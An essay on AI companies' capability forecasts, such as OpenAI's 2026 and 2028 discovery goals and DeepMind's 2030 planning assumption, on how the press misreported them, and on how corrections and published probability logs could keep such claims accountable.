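The forecast for 2026 therefore came true, but OpenAI was too cautious about mathematics. It expected "more significant discoveries" from 2028, at least 26 months after its post, and published the Navier–Stokes solution only ten months after it. The caution seems to have been sincere, since in January Weil still said of a groundbreaking discovery, "I don't think models are there yet." The embarrassment of the deleted posts also gave the company a reason to promise little.

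OpenAI wrote that it "could of course be wrong", and it was, though few readers would have expected its forecast to be too cautious. People tend to take a company's hedge as a reason to discount its optimism, and anyone who did so here would have ended up even further from the outcome. But all these results are in mathematics, where software can check an answer. They are weak evidence of how fast discoveries will come in materials science, drug development and climate modelling, which OpenAI's post also mentions.

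A fair paraphrase of the original would be "OpenAI expects AI to be capable of 'very small discoveries' in 2026 and is 'pretty confident' of more significant ones from 2028, though it says it could be wrong." By October 2026 Altman was using the present tense, writing, "We are entering a new era of discovery now." ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) quotes him correctly, but then says he was suggesting AI "is expected to make new findings", which turns his claim about the present back into a forecast.

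### Google DeepMind's 2030

In April 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper on preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). They were "highly uncertain" when powerful AI systems would arrive, but wrote that "we find it plausible that they will be developed by 2030". Because there might be very little time, they wanted safety measures that developers could put in place quickly whenever they became necessary.

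The sentence contains a weak forecast, because "plausible" means only that the chance is more than negligible. The paper uses it as a planning assumption and lists it among its "background assumptions". If preparing costs 1 unit and being caught unprepared costs 50, preparation is worth the money at any probability above 2%. Someone who gave powerful AI a 5% chance of arriving by 2030 could therefore have adopted the same plan as someone who gave it 60%.

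Shah and colleagues review forecasts with median dates from 2040 to 2061, and older ones for the 2020s, and warn against relying too heavily on any one of them. They also note that Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel Prize, wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years.

DeepMind defined what it was preparing for more precisely than most companies do. Its researchers used "short timelines" to mean that an AI system would match at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks before the end of the decade. But DeepMind's blog post *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) lowered the standard to matching humans at most cognitive tasks and said that this "could be here within the coming years". The post mentioned neither 2030 nor the researchers' uncertainty.

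The press went further:

- NDTV's *AI Could Achieve Human-Like Intelligence By 2030 And 'Destroy Mankind', Google Predicts* turned an assumption into a prediction. In its first sentence "by 2030" became "as early as 2030", which makes the latest year in the original the earliest.
- Karim, in *AI could permanently destroy humanity, predicts Google*, put the catastrophe in the headline. In the paper it is an example of the kind of harm the researchers want to prevent.
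- Madhyamam's *Human-like intelligence by 2030* attached the date to the catastrophe, reporting a prediction that AI "could 'permanently destroy humanity' by 2030".

In his newsletter *Import AI 407*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) ran the headline "DeepMind sees AGI by 2030" above a subheading that called this "a possibility". Only the subheading is accurate. The Decoder, with no more space than other outlets, described 2030 in one sentence as a possible date and said the estimate carried significant uncertainty.

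Readers who want a forecast from DeepMind can use its chief executive's. Demis Hassabis estimated in 2025 that early AGI systems could emerge within five to ten years, according to The Decoder. Parekh reported in *AI*, a 2026 newsletter post that quotes Axios, that Hassabis still broadly expected AGI around 2030 and now considered 2029 possible. If 2030 passes without AGI, that will count modestly against Hassabis's forecast, but not against the safety paper, which used the year for planning.

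### Should a company answer for a missed goal?

Some people hold that nobody should report a goal as a forecast. A company that says it may miss its goal has told the truth. If reporters treat every missed goal as a false prediction, companies will announce only easy goals or keep the hard ones secret, and the public will lose its best early information about what companies are trying to build.

Others reply that executives use these dates to raise money and shape policy, knowing that investors and officials will remember the year and forget the caveat. On this view, a warning such as "we may totally fail" is easy to add and shouldn't excuse a missed date.

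The second argument depends on whether anyone used the date to support a request, and that varies. OpenAI's November 2025 post contains both its forecast of discoveries and a request that most uses of AI face "minimal additional regulatory burdens". But OpenAI based that request on "today's capability levels", so it depended little on the 2028 date. Anthropic, by contrast, included its early date for powerful AI in its policy recommendations to the White House, as a reason for the government to act quickly.

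Ignoring caveats altogether would also be unfair, because it would treat Altman's "we may totally fail" and Musk's "for sure" as the same claim. It would reward Musk's habit of sounding certain, since forecasters would gain nothing by adding caveats.

The first argument fails when a company relies on the date in public and calls it only a goal after missing it. Suppose a company would be worth $200 billion if it met its target and $20 billion if it didn't. If it sells shares at a $100 billion valuation, the price implies a 44% chance of success, because 20 + 0.44 × 180 is about 100. If the managers privately think the chance is 10%, a fair valuation would be $38 billion. The warning "we may fail" is true in both cases, so buyers can't use it to work out which chance is closer to what the managers believe.

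A company should answer for the odds its requests implied. If it only announced a goal, it has only missed a goal. If it asked a government to prepare, it needed to believe the chance was high enough to justify preparing, perhaps 10%. If it asked investors to pay a price that assumed success, it needed much better odds, and reporters can fairly ask what its managers believed at the time.

A fair report of a miss should state plainly that the company missed the date. It should quote the original verb and any caveat from the time, ignore caveats that the company added later, and mention anything the company obtained by citing the date. The report also needs the company's record, since one miss proves little. If OpenAI were to miss its 2028 goal, the story could begin:

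> OpenAI has missed its goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. When Altman announced the goal in October 2025, he warned that the company "may totally fail". By its own measurements, OpenAI met its previous goal, an automated research intern, in September 2026.

The last sentence should keep "by its own measurements". Fortune (2026) included the same qualifier in five words when it reported that OpenAI had reached the intern goal "according to its own metrics".

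### How to correct an error

The Editors' Code of Practice, which many British newspapers follow, bars headlines that the article doesn't support. It also requires newspapers to correct significant inaccuracies promptly and prominently. Correcting a dated claim takes a few more steps.

A correction should quote the original words, because another paraphrase can introduce a new error. It should also name the exact change. For example, "we wrote 'by 2028' where OpenAI had written 'in 2028 and beyond'" is more useful than "Our story overstated OpenAI's position" because readers can see which words to replace. The AI Futures Project did this well in January 2026, when it sorted the press's mistakes by type and named the outlets that had made each one.

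Understatements need correcting too. Mathrubhumi's "may make only minor discoveries" gives readers an upper limit, but OpenAI had described the minimum it expected from AI. Few people complain about such errors because they make nobody look reckless, but an official who believed this one would have been badly unprepared for the autumn of 2026.

A correction can also go too far. Someone who objects to "Google predicts AGI by 2030" might write that Google doesn't expect AGI by 2030, which the researchers never said either. The Navier–Stokes proof is a harder case. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) announced the result in its headline. A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the computer-checked proof doesn't correspond to the proof in OpenAI's paper. It is accurate to write that OpenAI's code and paper don't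 match, but not that Cambridge refuted OpenAI. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution and the paper describes something different.

Here is a model correction for a story like Madhyamam's:

> An earlier version of this article reported that Google DeepMind had predicted that AI could destroy humanity by 2030. The company's researchers gave no date for such a disaster. They wrote that they were "highly uncertain" when powerful AI would arrive but found it "plausible" that it would be developed by 2030, and they used that year to plan how soon safety measures should be ready.

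The first sentence identifies the error, the second restores the quotation, and the third explains what the date was for. The third matters because, as the fire experiments suggest, people give up a false claim more easily when they have something to replace it with.

### What companies could publish

Companies could prevent much of this by publishing a probability, a definition of the goal, a judge and a log of changes with each date. The definition is the easiest to provide, since a team working toward a goal should already have one.

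OpenAI has used outside judges before, when five physicists assessed its Yang–Mills result. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they took about two weeks and checked that the computer code addressed the actual problem. They said they did not claim to fully understand the model's 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not released. A company should name such a panel when it sets the date, because a panel chosen afterwards may include only people who are likely to agree.

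The log should give a reason for every change. The AI Futures Project's list of its authors' past forecasts shows why it pays to write the reasons down at the time. Lifland recorded that he had moved his median for AGI to 2038 by January 2024, but he had forgotten exactly why. An invented log for an AI company's goal might look like this:

| Date of entry | Chance of meeting the goal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
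| December 2026 | 40% | first estimate |
| June 2027 | 30% | a safety pause cost three months |
| December 2027 | 55% | the system passed more trial projects than expected |

Anyone could score these entries once the date passed. If the company met the goal, the average Brier score would be 0.35, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always saying 50%. If it missed, the average would be 0.18. A single log wouldn't show whether the company forecasts well, but ten or twenty would begin to.

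Companies may resist publishing the probability of meeting a target, because staff and investors would hear "40%" as an expectation of failure. They could instead give the figure to an outside body to release on the target date. Readers would have no number until then, but the company could not decide after the fact how confident it had been.
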